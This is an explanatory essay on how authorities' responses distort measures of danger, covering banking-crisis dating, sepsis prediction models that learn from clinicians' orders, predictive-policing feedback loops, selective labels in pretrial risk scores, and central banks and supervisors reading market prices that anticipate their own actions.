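Baron and colleagues first checked that falls in bank shares reflect conditions at banks in particular. In their working paper of March 2020, a fall of at least 30 percent in a year predicted that bank credit would be 5.7 percentage points lower relative to GDP three years later. Falls in the shares of non-financial companies predicted lower GDP but had no relation to later bank credit. According to MIT News' *Not all banking crises involve panics*, the published paper found that a 30 percent fall in bank shares predicts a 2.7 percent drop in GDP after three years even when creditors don't panic.

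Share prices can also fall for reasons that have little to do with bank losses, so Baron and colleagues included an episode in their new list only if it had either a panic, in which creditors suddenly withdrew their money from much of the banking system, or a 30 percent fall in bank shares together with widespread bank failures. They dated each crisis to the year when bank shares were first 30 percent below their previous peak, or used the earlier lists' date if shares never fell that far.

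In the working paper, this procedure added 27 crises that were missing from six earlier lists and removed 53 that were on at least one of them. Some of the added crises were recent, such as the eurozone crises of 2011, but others had been forgotten, such as Belgium's in 1876, when several banks failed and bank shares lost 37 percent of their value. GDP fell more in the added crises than in the average crisis on the new list, while the removed crises were considerably milder.

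Some of the removed crises were plain errors. Reinhart and Rogoff had included Germany in 1977 with the note that "Giro institutions faced problems", but Baron and colleagues found no sign of unusual trouble in newspapers from the time, and bank shares had fallen by only 12 percent. A supposed Italian crisis of 1935 had passed from one study to another. The main crisis had broken out in 1930, and the only bank to fail in 1935 was one that the state had nationalized years earlier and was now liquidating.

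Share prices also support the claim that the older lists date crises late. On average, bank shares had fallen 30 percent from their peak 2.9 months before the earliest date on any of the six lists. The true gap is probably longer, because the lists usually give only a year and Baron and colleagues counted every crisis as starting in January. If a crisis really began in June, the gap would be five months longer. This comparison avoids the main weakness in Boyd and colleagues' test because it doesn't depend on later years of the same crisis. But some of the listed dates refer to bank runs, so it doesn't directly measure how long governments waited before a rescue.

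Panics usually came later still. The 30 percent fall came before the panic in 69 of the 93 crises with suitable monthly data, and on average it came 7.5 months earlier across all 93. American bank shares peaked in January 2007 and were down 30 percent by February 2008, but the panic phase of that crisis began only in September 2008, more than a year and a half after the peak.

This list still depends partly on government action. Baron and colleagues define bank failures broadly enough to include forced mergers, nationalizations and injections of public money into banks close to failing, so a rescue can help confirm a crisis suggested by a fall in share prices. Share prices also reflect what investors expect the government to do. Baron and colleagues acknowledge that bank shares may fall partly because firms and households are in financial trouble, so their results don't prove that bank losses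 caused the later fall in output.

### What rescue dates miss and what they capture

Chaudron and de Haan report three objections that Jürgen von Hagen and Tai-Kuang Ho raised to dating crises by interventions. Von Hagen and Ho proposed an index of money market pressure instead. An intervention may concern only a few banks and not the whole system. Governments mostly act after a crisis has done significant damage, so the recorded start may be too late. And central banks sometimes solve a problem before the government needs to intervene, so those crises never enter the data. Their omission creates selection bias, because the missing crises differ systematically from the recorded ones.

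Selection can also hide a serious crisis. The earlier lists left out Canada during the Great Depression, when it had no banking panic and only one bank failure. But a study that Baron and colleagues cite found that the large Canadian banks were insolvent at market values, and estimated that more than 40 percent of the loans at the Bank of Montreal, the country's largest bank, were bad. The banks stayed open because regulators chose not to enforce their rules and depositors believed that the state would protect them.

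Chaudron and de Haan nevertheless judged Laeven and Valencia's database, with its explicit test for interventions, to be the most accurate of the three they compared. They picked four crises on which the databases differed strongly, the American savings and loan crisis and those in Japan, Norway and Turkey. For each, they reconstructed how many banks had failed and what share of the banking system they made up, looking for years when failed banks held at least 10 percent of the system's assets or had lost at least 10 percent of its equity.

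Chaudron and de Haan's result suggests that a strict rule about interventions can track bank failures better than looser expert judgment does, which is a good reason not to dismiss rescue dates. But the test covered only four crises, and its measure of bank failure includes some official decisions, since it counts a bank as failed if another bank took it over with government help.

Rescues may also be a good sign of how severe a crisis was. Governments don't lightly nationalize banks or freeze deposits, so a country that has taken several of these measures has probably had a serious crisis. Baron and colleagues compared their list with Laeven and Valencia's for 1970 to 2012 and found that the crises on Laeven and Valencia's list were slightly more severe on average. They suggest that this may be because Laeven and Valencia include only crises bad enough to need several kinds of major intervention.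 This criterion is an advantage for an economist who wants a sample of undoubtedly severe crises.

Dating crises by rescues becomes a drawback when an economist compares countries whose governments have different thresholds for intervening. In *Banking-Crisis Interventions Across Time and Space*, Metrick and Schmelzing (2021) collected 1,946 interventions in 143 countries, going back to the Roman Empire. They found that the pattern of intervention varies significantly with a country's income, public finances, political system and currency regime. Part of that variation may reflect real differences between crises, since rich and poor countries have different banks. But if a government's finances also affect how readily it pays for a rescue, two countries with equal bank losses can have different entries on the list. A study of whether public debt causes banking crises would then have the same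 problem as the studies of deposit insurance.

Newer databases make it easier to separate a crisis from the government's response to it. Baron and Dieckelmann (2019), in *Historical Banking Crises*, extended the list based on share prices into a database that also covers each crisis's causes, bank failures, panics and policy responses. Economists can use it to study how bad conditions became before a government acted, which is impossible if the government's action is the only evidence of trouble.

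## How do prediction models learn the decision instead of the danger?

A statistical model can come to depend on a decision-maker's responses without anyone intending it, whereas the economists who dated banking crises by rescues knew they were counting rescues. Developers train the model on records of what professionals did, and it gives weight to signs that those professionals suspected a problem, because those signs predict the recorded outcome well. Hospital software that warns of sepsis is an example.

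### How suspicion gets into a sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment improves survival, but the symptoms are vague. A doctor quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) says it can be hard to tell which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care. Many US hospitals therefore run software that calculates a risk score from each patient's electronic record every 15 or 20 minutes.

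*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* separates the clinician-initiated data in these records, such as prescriptions and non-routine test orders, from everything else. A rapid pulse is evidence about the patient's body, while an order for a blood culture, which tests for microbes in the blood, is evidence that a doctor already suspects an infection.

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 p.m., orders a blood culture at 2:10 and starts antibiotics at 2:30. Both orders enter the record and raise the patient's risk score, and the model issues an alert at 2:45. At 5:00 the patient's kidneys begin to fail, and the case meets the formal definition of sepsis. An evaluator who measures from the alert to 5:00 will credit the model with more than two hours' warning, although the alert came 45 minutes after the doctor became suspicious. Data scientists call this label leakage, because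 the model's inputs contain information about the answer it is supposed to predict.

Responses can also be part of the outcome a model learns to predict. Under Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, a patient has sepsis if organ function worsens around the time of a suspected infection. Researchers who apply it to electronic records usually count an infection as suspected only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A recorded case of sepsis therefore requires a response from clinicians as well as an illness, much as Laeven and Valencia's definition of a banking crisis requires an intervention as well as financial distress.

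Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released a sepsis model in 2018 that had both problems. Its inputs included antibiotics. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* also objected that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which depend on what clinicians diagnosed and what the hospital charged for.

### Scoring the model before clinicians act

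In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how well Epic's first model performed before clinicians had acted. They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the model's highest score up to a cut-off time, then repeated the analysis with earlier cut-offs.

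The latest cut-off was the patient's discharge, and the one before it was when the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The earliest was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use to check for severe illness), if that order came before the patient met the criteria. The order came first in 85 percent of sepsis cases.

The main measure of accuracy was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5. The other columns below use the hospital's alert threshold, a score of six out of 100.

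| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until sepsis criteria met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until criteria met or first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the model was no better than chance. When the researchers tested each kind of order separately, accuracy fell most with a cut-off at the blood culture (0.53) and hardly at all with a cut-off at fluids (0.61). Kamran and colleagues note that clinicians may order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so we would expect this pattern if the model relied on their suspicion.

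Part of the decline occurs because an earlier cut-off also leaves less data about the patient. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a loss of 0.09, while Epic's model lost 0.15. More than half of the decline in Epic's model may therefore come from predicting with less data, and the rest from its dependence on what clinicians had done.

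### What changed in the second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that switched to the Sepsis-3 definition. Epic said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that this definition hadn't existed when it developed the first model. The new version also replaced the original regression formula with a large set of decision trees that each hospital can retrain on its own patients. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

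In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers also excluded scores generated after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. At Michigan, where the old model had done no better than chance, the AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.80. The two Michigan studies defined sepsis differently, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but the new version depends much less on clinicians having acted first.

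A second evaluation is less clear on this point. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version silently in nine hospitals, so its scores could not influence treatment. Its AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 and did not fall when they counted only scores from before blood cultures or antibiotics. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, it fell to 0.75, yet they reported no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognized sepsis. A measure of the model's precision rose in the lactate comparison, which may mean that the mix of patients had also changed. Wong and colleagues found no comparable drop before lactate orders at any of their four sites.

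These figures also overstate how useful the alerts are at the bedside, because they use only the highest score from each hospital stay. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUROC of 0.86 by that method but 0.62 when they assessed predictions hour by hour. There were about 24 false alerts for each true one. The researchers tested a version of the model that the hospitals had not retrained on their own patients, which may have lowered its accuracy.

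Moving the cut-off earlier removes clinicians' orders from the inputs but not from the outcome. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their definition left out sepsis that clinicians never treated. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis, and clinicians treat 90 and overlook 10. A model that flags only the 90 treated patients will appear to make no errors. A model that flags all 100 will score worse, because the 10 alerts that could have helped most will count as false alarms.

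The definition can also date the onset of sepsis late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and suggested starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A warning three hours before that onset time could therefore come four hours after many clinicians would have begun treatment. However, clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case for a survey than on a busy ward, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

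### Arrests as a measure of crime

Police records depend on where officers go and what they do there, as well as on how much crime there is. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with an estimate of drug use based on a national health survey and a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas with largely non-white and low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

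Lum and Isaac then ran the police records for each day of 2011 through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime-forecasting software. It mostly flagged places where arrests were already overrepresented. Police following it would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. Lum and Isaac concluded that such software "is predicting future policing, not future crime". The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use predictions PredPol had made for a police force. The drug use estimates also relied on a national health survey, which may have missed local differences.

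If police follow the forecasts, the crimes they record on patrol become data for the next forecasts. Lum and Isaac simulated this by adding 20 percent to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent police. The gap between the forecasts for targeted places and those for other places kept growing. The 20 percent was an assumption, so the simulation shows how such a loop works but doesn't measure its strength in a real city.

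*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a mathematical model of two districts and one officer. Each day the officer patrols one district, chosen at random with a probability equal to its share of all recorded crimes. Suppose North and South have equal crime, and a day's patrol in either has a 10 percent chance of finding an incident. North starts with more recorded crimes because police used to patrol it more.

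| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Records at the start | 30 | 10 |
| Expected patrol days out of 1,000 | 750 | 250 |
| Expected incidents found | 75 | 25 |
| Expected records at the end | 105 | 35 |

The new data seem to confirm that North has three times as much crime. The split varies by chance from run to run, and North's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting records. With these numbers, the share averages 75 percent and nearly always falls between 60 and 90 percent. More years of patrols won't show that the districts are equally safe.

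When the true crime rates differ, the share of patrols sent to the district with more crime eventually approaches 100 percent, whatever the starting records. This happens even if a patrol has a 10 percent chance of finding an incident in one district and an 11 percent chance in the other, though with a difference this small it can take an extremely long time. If police keep every record, the lower-crime district's records must multiply about ten-billion-fold before the ratio between the two districts' records shifts by a factor of ten. Larger differences in crime speed this up, as does deleting old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, deleting each old record with a probability of 1 percent a day. Within 1,000 days, the simulation was sending essentially all patrols to the district with more incidents, which had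 only 57 percent of the total.

The runaway result assumes that patrols follow past records and that crimes enter the data only when an officer finds them. It doesn't require biased officers, because the model assumes they find crime at its true rate wherever they go. Reports from residents weaken the loop. If residents report crime at its true rate and their reports count as much as officers' discoveries, the formula gives the first Oakland district 60 percent of patrols, slightly more than the correct share of 57 percent.

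Ensign and colleagues' correction discards some of the incidents officers discover, in proportion to how often they patrol each district. If officers spend 75 percent of their days in North, the police drop 75 percent of the incidents found there and 25 percent of those found in South. In the example, about 19 new records would remain from each district, which correctly indicates equal crime. When the researchers filtered PredPol's inputs this way, its forecasts fluctuated widely around the correct ratio.

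The correction works because a police force knows how it divides its patrols. The correction can't account for what officers do once they arrive, such as stopping more people per hour in one district than in another. Ensign and colleagues warn that it might fail if discovered and reported incidents don't track true crime rates.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that, without such a correction, making a model better at predicting arrests can make it worse at predicting crime. Suppose police catch one offense in five in one neighborhood and one in ten in another. Two past arrests then suggest that a resident of the first neighborhood has committed about ten offenses and a resident of the second about twenty. But a model trained on arrests will tend to give the first resident the higher score, because heavier policing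 makes another arrest more likely.

In that case, leaving the neighborhood out of the model makes it less accurate in predicting arrests but more accurate in predicting offending. This holds only if where people live has little to do with how much crime they commit. Nobody has a full record of offenses to check that against, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate offending even when they used real arrest data.

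### Outcomes that a decision hides

A decision can also determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that when a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have committed another crime or missed the court date. Risk scores are meant to predict these outcomes, but developers can observe them only for defendants whom judges released. Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in 2017.

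Let Y = 1 if a defendant would reoffend after release, X be the facts in the file, and D = 1 if the judge detains the defendant. A court wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of reoffending given the file. A model trained on released defendants instead estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 0). *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes this substitution for human decisions in general.

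The two probabilities can be far apart if the judge knows something that isn't in the file. Suppose 200 defendants have identical files, but 100 of them make threats in court. If released, half of that group would reoffend, compared with 10 percent of the others, so the true rate is 30 percent. The judge releases 10 of the defendants who made threats and 90 of the others, and 14 of these 100 people reoffend. The model therefore learns a risk of 14 percent, and it would learn an even lower one if the judge were better at spotting danger. A court that relied on the 14 percent figure to release everyone with such a file would see more than twice as much reoffending as it expected.

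An analyst who has only the files and the outcomes of released defendants can't recover the 30 percent. The true rate could be anywhere from 7 percent, if none of the 100 detained people would have reoffended, to 57 percent, if all of them would have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains only partial answers when the decision-maker has information missing from the data. To get exact answers, it assumes, in effect, that release is unrelated to reoffending once the recorded facts are known, and that no kind of defendant is always detained. The first assumption fails here because of the threats in court.

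The same problem arises when evaluating a finished model. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for testing a new system come from the human decisions it is supposed to improve. Releasing some defendants at random would solve the statistical problem, but few courts could accept that.

### When copied judgment is useful

Professional judgment is informative, and some developers set out to capture it. CONCERN, an early warning system for hospitals, infers from patterns in nurses' record-keeping that they are worried about a patient. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, there is evidence that a nurse's concern is a valid reason to intervene without waiting for physical changes, yet other staff rarely look at the comments in which nurses record it.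 The system passes this concern on to doctors.

Using the response this way is sound because the doctors don't already have the information. An outsider who hasn't seen a regulator's inspection reports can likewise learn from its decisions. The trial protocol for CONCERN also included plans to test the system against outcomes such as deaths and cardiac arrests, which don't depend on whether anyone was worried. Some of its other outcomes, such as length of stay and unplanned transfers to intensive care, partly reflect clinicians' decisions.

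Experts' decisions can also help fill the gaps left by selective labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes learning from experts' decisions where they are very confident and from observed outcomes everywhere else. A later paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), tested a similar combination in simulations that included the conditions of a child maltreatment hotline, where outcomes are observed only if a worker investigates a call. The combination performed best in every simulation except its known failure case. Experts may agree because they share a bias, and a model that treats their agreement as correct will copy that bias.

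A model that copies professionals can make their judgment available to colleagues and in places where no expert is on duty. It can also forecast their workload, just as past call-outs can be used to forecast a fire brigade's. It is much less useful for telling professionals something they don't already know. For example, if a blood culture order triggers an infection alert, the doctor who ordered the culture already suspected an infection. The model is also poorly suited to judging professionals' decisions. If a city used arrest forecasts to check whether police were patrolling the right districts, it would be checking the patrols against records they had produced.

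## What changes when the indicator sets off the response?

So far, analysts have used an authority's responses to measure a danger. An authority can also act on an indicator that other people produce, and those people may already have allowed for the response they expect. Suppose drone insurers publish a yearly forecast of fatal accidents, and the regulator restricts drones whenever the forecast is high. One spring the insurers discover a serious fault in a popular drone model. If they expect the regulator to ground it, they will forecast few accidents, and the regulator will see no reason to act. If they expect the regulator to do nothing, they will forecast many accidents, and it will ground the model. Either way, the regulator does the opposite of what the insurers expected.

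The Covid-19 forecast discussed earlier did not come true because policymakers acted on its warning. The insurers expect the regulator to react, so their forecast may no longer contain the warning when the regulator reads it.

### A central bank that follows private forecasts

Central banks face this problem when they set interest rates based on other people's forecasts of inflation. A bank that wants inflation of 2 percent could raise rates whenever professional forecasters expect more than that. But forecasters who trust the bank to succeed will predict 2 percent whatever pressures are building in the economy. The bank then sees a forecast on target, which doesn't tell it whether to raise rates, cut them or leave them alone.

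Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, analyzed such policies in a model where prices adjust slowly and shocks affect both supply and demand. They showed that if a central bank strictly targets private forecasts, there is typically no rational expectations equilibrium, a situation in which people's expectations are right on average, given what they know, and fit with what everyone else is doing.

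Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, had already shown why with a few lines of algebra. Let π be the amount by which inflation will exceed its target, and suppose that

π = s + u + e,

where s is inflationary pressure that a private forecaster can see and the bank can't, u is the effect of the bank's policy, and e is unpredictable. The bank would like to set u = −s. It sees only the forecast, f, so it sets u = −λf, where λ is the strength of its reaction. A competent forecaster allows for that reaction and publishes f = s − λf, which means that f = s/(1 + λ).

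If λ is 1, the forecast is half the true pressure, so the bank should raise λ to 2. Once the forecaster allows for that, the forecast falls to a third of the pressure, and the bank should raise λ to 3. The best λ is always one more than the λ the forecaster has allowed for, so neither λ nor the forecast ever settles. The table below shows the outcomes when the pressure is 6 percentage points.

| Bank's reaction λ | Forecast f | Effect of policy u | Inflation above target |
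|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | −4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | −5 | 1 |
| 59 | 0.1 | −5.9 | 0.1 |

A bank that reacts strongly enough can bring inflation as close to its target as it likes. Woodford considers such a strong reaction unattractive because it gives the forecaster extreme power over the economy. With λ at 59, a forecast error of a tenth of a percentage point would change inflation by almost six percentage points.

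Bernanke and Woodford also found that looser rules based on forecasts are especially prone to indeterminacy, where several equilibria are possible and nothing in the model selects one. Woodford's earlier paper describes how this can happen. Suppose a bank expands the money supply whenever interest rates rise, because it takes high rates as a sign that people need more money. But rates also rise when people expect inflation. If people start to expect inflation for no good reason, rates go up and the bank creates more money, which causes the inflation they expected.

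Bernanke and Woodford concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank must ultimately rely on its own structural model of what causes inflation and how the bank's actions affect it. Woodford had similarly distinguished indicators that measure the causes of inflation, whether or not anyone expects prices to rise, from those that work only because market participants have noticed the causes and expect inflation to follow. He argued that indicators of causes are better guides to policy, although advocates of new indicators often preferred those based on expectations. Indicators of causes are also much closer to an independent measurement of risk.

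A bank can still learn from outsiders if it asks them to forecast shocks. According to Woolsey (2011), in *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast*, the two economists accept that a bank could feed private forecasts of shocks into its own model. In the algebra above, the bank would ask for s instead of π, and a forecaster can estimate s without guessing what the bank will do. Woolsey objects that Bernanke and Woodford assume forecasters know the true model of the economy, in which case the bank could hire one. Since nobody knows the true model, Woolsey thinks the bank should also adjust its policy somewhat when private forecasts disagree with its own.

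### A share price with two meanings

Financial markets create a similar difficulty for supervisors who watch prices to decide when to rescue a firm. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, analyzed it in a general model, but a simplified example captures the main idea. A firm is worth θ if nobody intervenes, and a rescue adds 10 to its value. Traders know θ. The supervisor doesn't, and wants to rescue the firm only if θ is below 50, because rescues are costly. A low θ corresponds to a high underlying risk, and the cutoff of 50 is the supervisor's action threshold. If traders expect the supervisor to decide correctly, they will set these prices:

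| Value without a rescue | Expected response | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Rescue | 45 |
| 45 | Rescue | 55 |
| 55 | None | 55 |
| 65 | None | 65 |

A price of 55 can therefore belong to either a weak firm that traders expect the supervisor to rescue or a sound firm that needs no help. The same is true of every price from 50 to just under 60.

The supervisor can tell the weak firm from the sound one with private information, such as an inspection, if that information is precise enough. If the inspectors' estimate of θ can be wrong by up to 4, it will be between 41 and 49 for the weak firm and between 51 and 59 for the sound one, so the supervisor can always tell them apart. If the error can reach 6, the ranges are 39 to 51 and 49 to 61, and an estimate of 50 could come from either firm.

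The two possible values are as far apart as the amount the rescue adds. If T is that amount for a firm at the threshold, and κ (kappa) is the largest possible error in the inspectors' estimate, the supervisor can always tell the firms apart when

κ < T/2.

Here the limit is 5. A more valuable rescue makes the condition easier to meet because it increases the difference between firms with the same price.

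Neither source of information would be enough by itself. An estimate of 48 with an error of up to 4 means that the firm is worth between 44 and 52, so it could be on either side of the threshold. Combined with a price of 55, the estimate implies that the firm is worth 45. Bond and colleagues call the two kinds of information complementary, and this holds even though the traders in their model know the firm's condition perfectly. In an earlier version about banks, *Market-Based Regulation and the Informational Content of Prices*, Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2006) concluded that regulators should keep using their other sources when they learn from prices.

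When the supervisor's information is poor, the model has no equilibrium. The simplest case is a supervisor who has only the price. If two firms with different values had the same price, the supervisor would treat them identically. One would still be worth more than the other, so traders would not give them the same price. Each price must therefore correspond to a single value. But a supervisor who could infer θ from the price would rescue exactly the firms below 50, and then firms worth 45 and 55 would both trade at 55, which is a contradiction. In the example, equilibrium fails whenever the inspectors' error can exceed 5. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trade, in which dealers stop quoting prices for some firms because they would lose money on them.

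Just inside the limit, the model can have extra equilibria in which the supervisor makes mistakes. They arise when the price follows a curve as the firm improves, so they don't occur with the straight-line prices above. A share's value, for instance, climbs faster the better the firm is doing. Suppose the supervisor watches share prices, the inspectors' error can be up to 4.8, and traders expect the supervisor to rescue a firm worth 52 about half the time. That expectation raises the firm's share price, perhaps to that of a firm worth 47 that is certain to be rescued. The two firms' values are only 5 apart, so the inspectors can't always distinguish them. If the supervisor intervenes when in doubt, it will rescue the firm worth 52 about half the time, as traders expected.

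When a supervisor watches share prices, the extra equilibria involve too many rescues. The value of a bond levels off as a firm becomes safer, and a supervisor who watches bond prices may instead carry out too few rescues. Better inspections eliminate both mistakes.

### Responses that lower the price

The ambiguity disappears if the supervisor's action makes the security less valuable. Suppose the supervisor closes weak banks and sells their assets quickly to repay depositors, which costs the other investors 10. A bank worth 45 then trades at 35, while one worth 55 still trades at 55. Weaker banks always have lower prices, so each price corresponds to only one underlying value. Bond and colleagues prove that in this case the supervisor can always make its preferred decision, however poor its private information.

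That result assumes that prices already contain everything traders know. Bond and Goldstein (2011), in *Government intervention and information aggregation by prices*, dropped this assumption and studied risk-averse traders who each hold a small piece of information. If the government closes weak banks based on its own information, it magnifies the gains and losses that traders face. They then trade less on what they know, which makes the price less informative. The government can reduce this problem by relying more on the price.

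For rescues, the effect is the opposite. When a government uses its own information to help weak firms, it reduces traders' losses, which encourages them to trade. The more it relies on the price, the less of this protection it gives them. Bond and Goldstein therefore find that, for moderate rescues, a government does better if it commits in advance to giving prices somewhat less weight than seems best once it has seen them. They suggest that an official who trusts the government's own information too much could produce the same result without such a commitment.

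### Separating the risk from the expected response

Bond and colleagues examined other ways to help a supervisor with imperfect information. Watching shares and bonds together removes the extra equilibria, because shares alone can lead only to too many rescues and bonds alone only to too few. Publishing the inspectors' estimate before trading begins also removes them, because traders then know what the supervisor knows. Neither measure helps if the estimate is too imprecise. Disclosure may also make the estimate less precise, because a bank may be less open with inspectors who will publish their findings. Bond and Goldstein add that, when the government rescues weak firms, publishing its information about them reduces traders' incentive to trade on their own information, whereas publishing its policy goal increases that incentive.

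A supervisor could instead commit to a rule based only on the price, such as rescuing any firm that trades below 50. Under that rule, a firm worth 45 without a rescue has no equilibrium price. If traders expect a rescue, they will pay 55, which is too high to trigger one. If they expect no rescue, they will pay 45, which triggers it. Other rules do have an equilibrium, but Bond and colleagues prove that the supervisor must then depart from its preferred decisions over a range of values at least as wide as the amount a rescue adds, which is 10 here.

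The most effective remedy in their model is a prediction market on the intervention itself. Traders trade a contract that pays 1 if the supervisor intervenes and 0 if it doesn't. If the firm trades at 55 and the contract at 1, the firm must be worth 45 without intervention. If the contract trades at 0, the firm is worth 55. This works no matter how poor the supervisor's own information is. A forecast of the response is therefore useful as long as it is kept separate from the measure of risk. The share price combines the two, so the expected rescue hides the firm's condition unless the supervisor knows how much that expectation adds to the price and can subtract it.

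The contract requires an intervention that everyone can observe and verify, and the result depends on traders knowing the firm's true condition. Bond and colleagues cite federal funds futures as an existing market of this kind. These contracts depend on the short-term interest rate that the US Federal Reserve controls. In *What Policymakers Can Learn from Asset Prices*, a speech given as a Federal Reserve governor, Bernanke (2004) described using them to check whether the market had understood the central bank's plans. But he said that setting policy to meet the market's expectations "quickly degenerates into a hall of mirrors". He also warned that the futures can mislead beyond about six months, because their prices include compensation for risk.

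Another approach, from later theory, is to redesign the response. Valenzuela-Stookey and Poggi (2021), in *Market-Based Mechanisms*, asked which price-based rules produce a single outcome and also prevent traders from triggering a large response by moving the price slightly. They found that, when policymakers are uncertain about only one quantity, a rule can do both only if the price never reverses direction as that quantity rises. The all-or-nothing rescue violates this condition because the price drops from almost 60 to 50 as the firm's value rises past 50.

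Varying aid gradually with the price can make each price correspond to one underlying value again. Suppose the supervisor gives 10 when the price is below 50, nothing when it is above 60, and 60 minus the price in between. A firm worth 45 then receives 7.5 and trades at 52.5, and a firm worth 55 receives 2.5 and trades at 57.5. A trader who nudges the price can change the aid only slightly. But the weak firm gets less help than the supervisor would like, and the sound firm gets some that it doesn't need. Authorities can adjust the size of a loan in this way more easily than they can impose part of a ban.

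### How well the theory fits the evidence

There is good evidence that prices reflect the expected response. Bond and colleagues cite a study in which the debt of weaker banks rose in price after an unexpectedly poor examination rating, as it would if investors expected supervisors to step in and improve the bank. Other studies they cite found only a weak relationship between a bank's risk and the price of its debt when government support was more likely. Bond and Goldstein describe a similar pattern during the financial crisis, when speculation about what the US government would do largely drove the markets in the weeks before it announced support for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, Citigroup and General Motors. These findings make it harder to treat bank share prices as a measure of bank distress alone.

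In October 1979 the Federal Reserve began to put more emphasis on the growth of the money supply. Morris and Shin (2005), in *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices*, cite a study of how the yield on three-month Treasury bills changed in the 90 minutes around each weekly money supply announcement. The variance of those changes was more than thirty times as large in the three years after the policy change as in the two years before it. The Federal Reserve was already publishing the figures, but traders now had a stronger reason to watch them. Interest rates also became generally more volatile after 1979, so the announcements may not account for the whole increase.

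Morris and Shin worry that the better a central bank becomes at shaping the market's beliefs, the more it will see "merely its own reflection". They cite research on forecasts of inflation six to ten years ahead. In the United States and the euro area, these forecasts still responded to recent inflation, but in five countries whose central banks had inflation targets, including Canada and the United Kingdom, they no longer did. Economists usually regard this as a success, because stable expectations help keep inflation stable. Morris and Shin accept that benefit but point out that a central bank gets no warning from a forecast that never moves.

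It is harder to show that authorities have made worse decisions as a result. The studies of bank debt show that expected support influences prices, but not that a supervisor misread a price and rescued the wrong bank. Bond and colleagues explain why the usual tests may not settle this. If low prices lead to interventions and expected interventions raise prices, a simple comparison will find only a weak relationship between prices and interventions, just as it would if supervisors ignored prices altogether. They therefore recommend methods that allow for influence in both directions.

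Some central banks already work much as Bernanke and Woodford advised. In *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, Woodford reports that the Bank of England, Sweden's Riksbank and others make their own projections of the economy and use them to explain their policy. These banks therefore don't have to depend on private forecasts that assume they will succeed, though their own models may still be wrong.

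### When a successful response hides the danger

A response can also remove the evidence of the danger it responds to. In Woodford's statistical example, a central bank sees the inflationary pressure, s, and offsets it completely. Inflation then varies only by chance, so an economist who studies the records will find that s does not predict it. If the bank stopped watching s for this reason, the inflation would return.

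The same applies to any danger that people have worked to prevent. Suppose an organization records 20 computer failures after an expensive repair program. Without the program there might have been 1,000, in which case the repairs prevented 98 percent of them, or there might have been 20 anyway. The number of failures alone doesn't show whether people averted a large danger or overestimated a small one.

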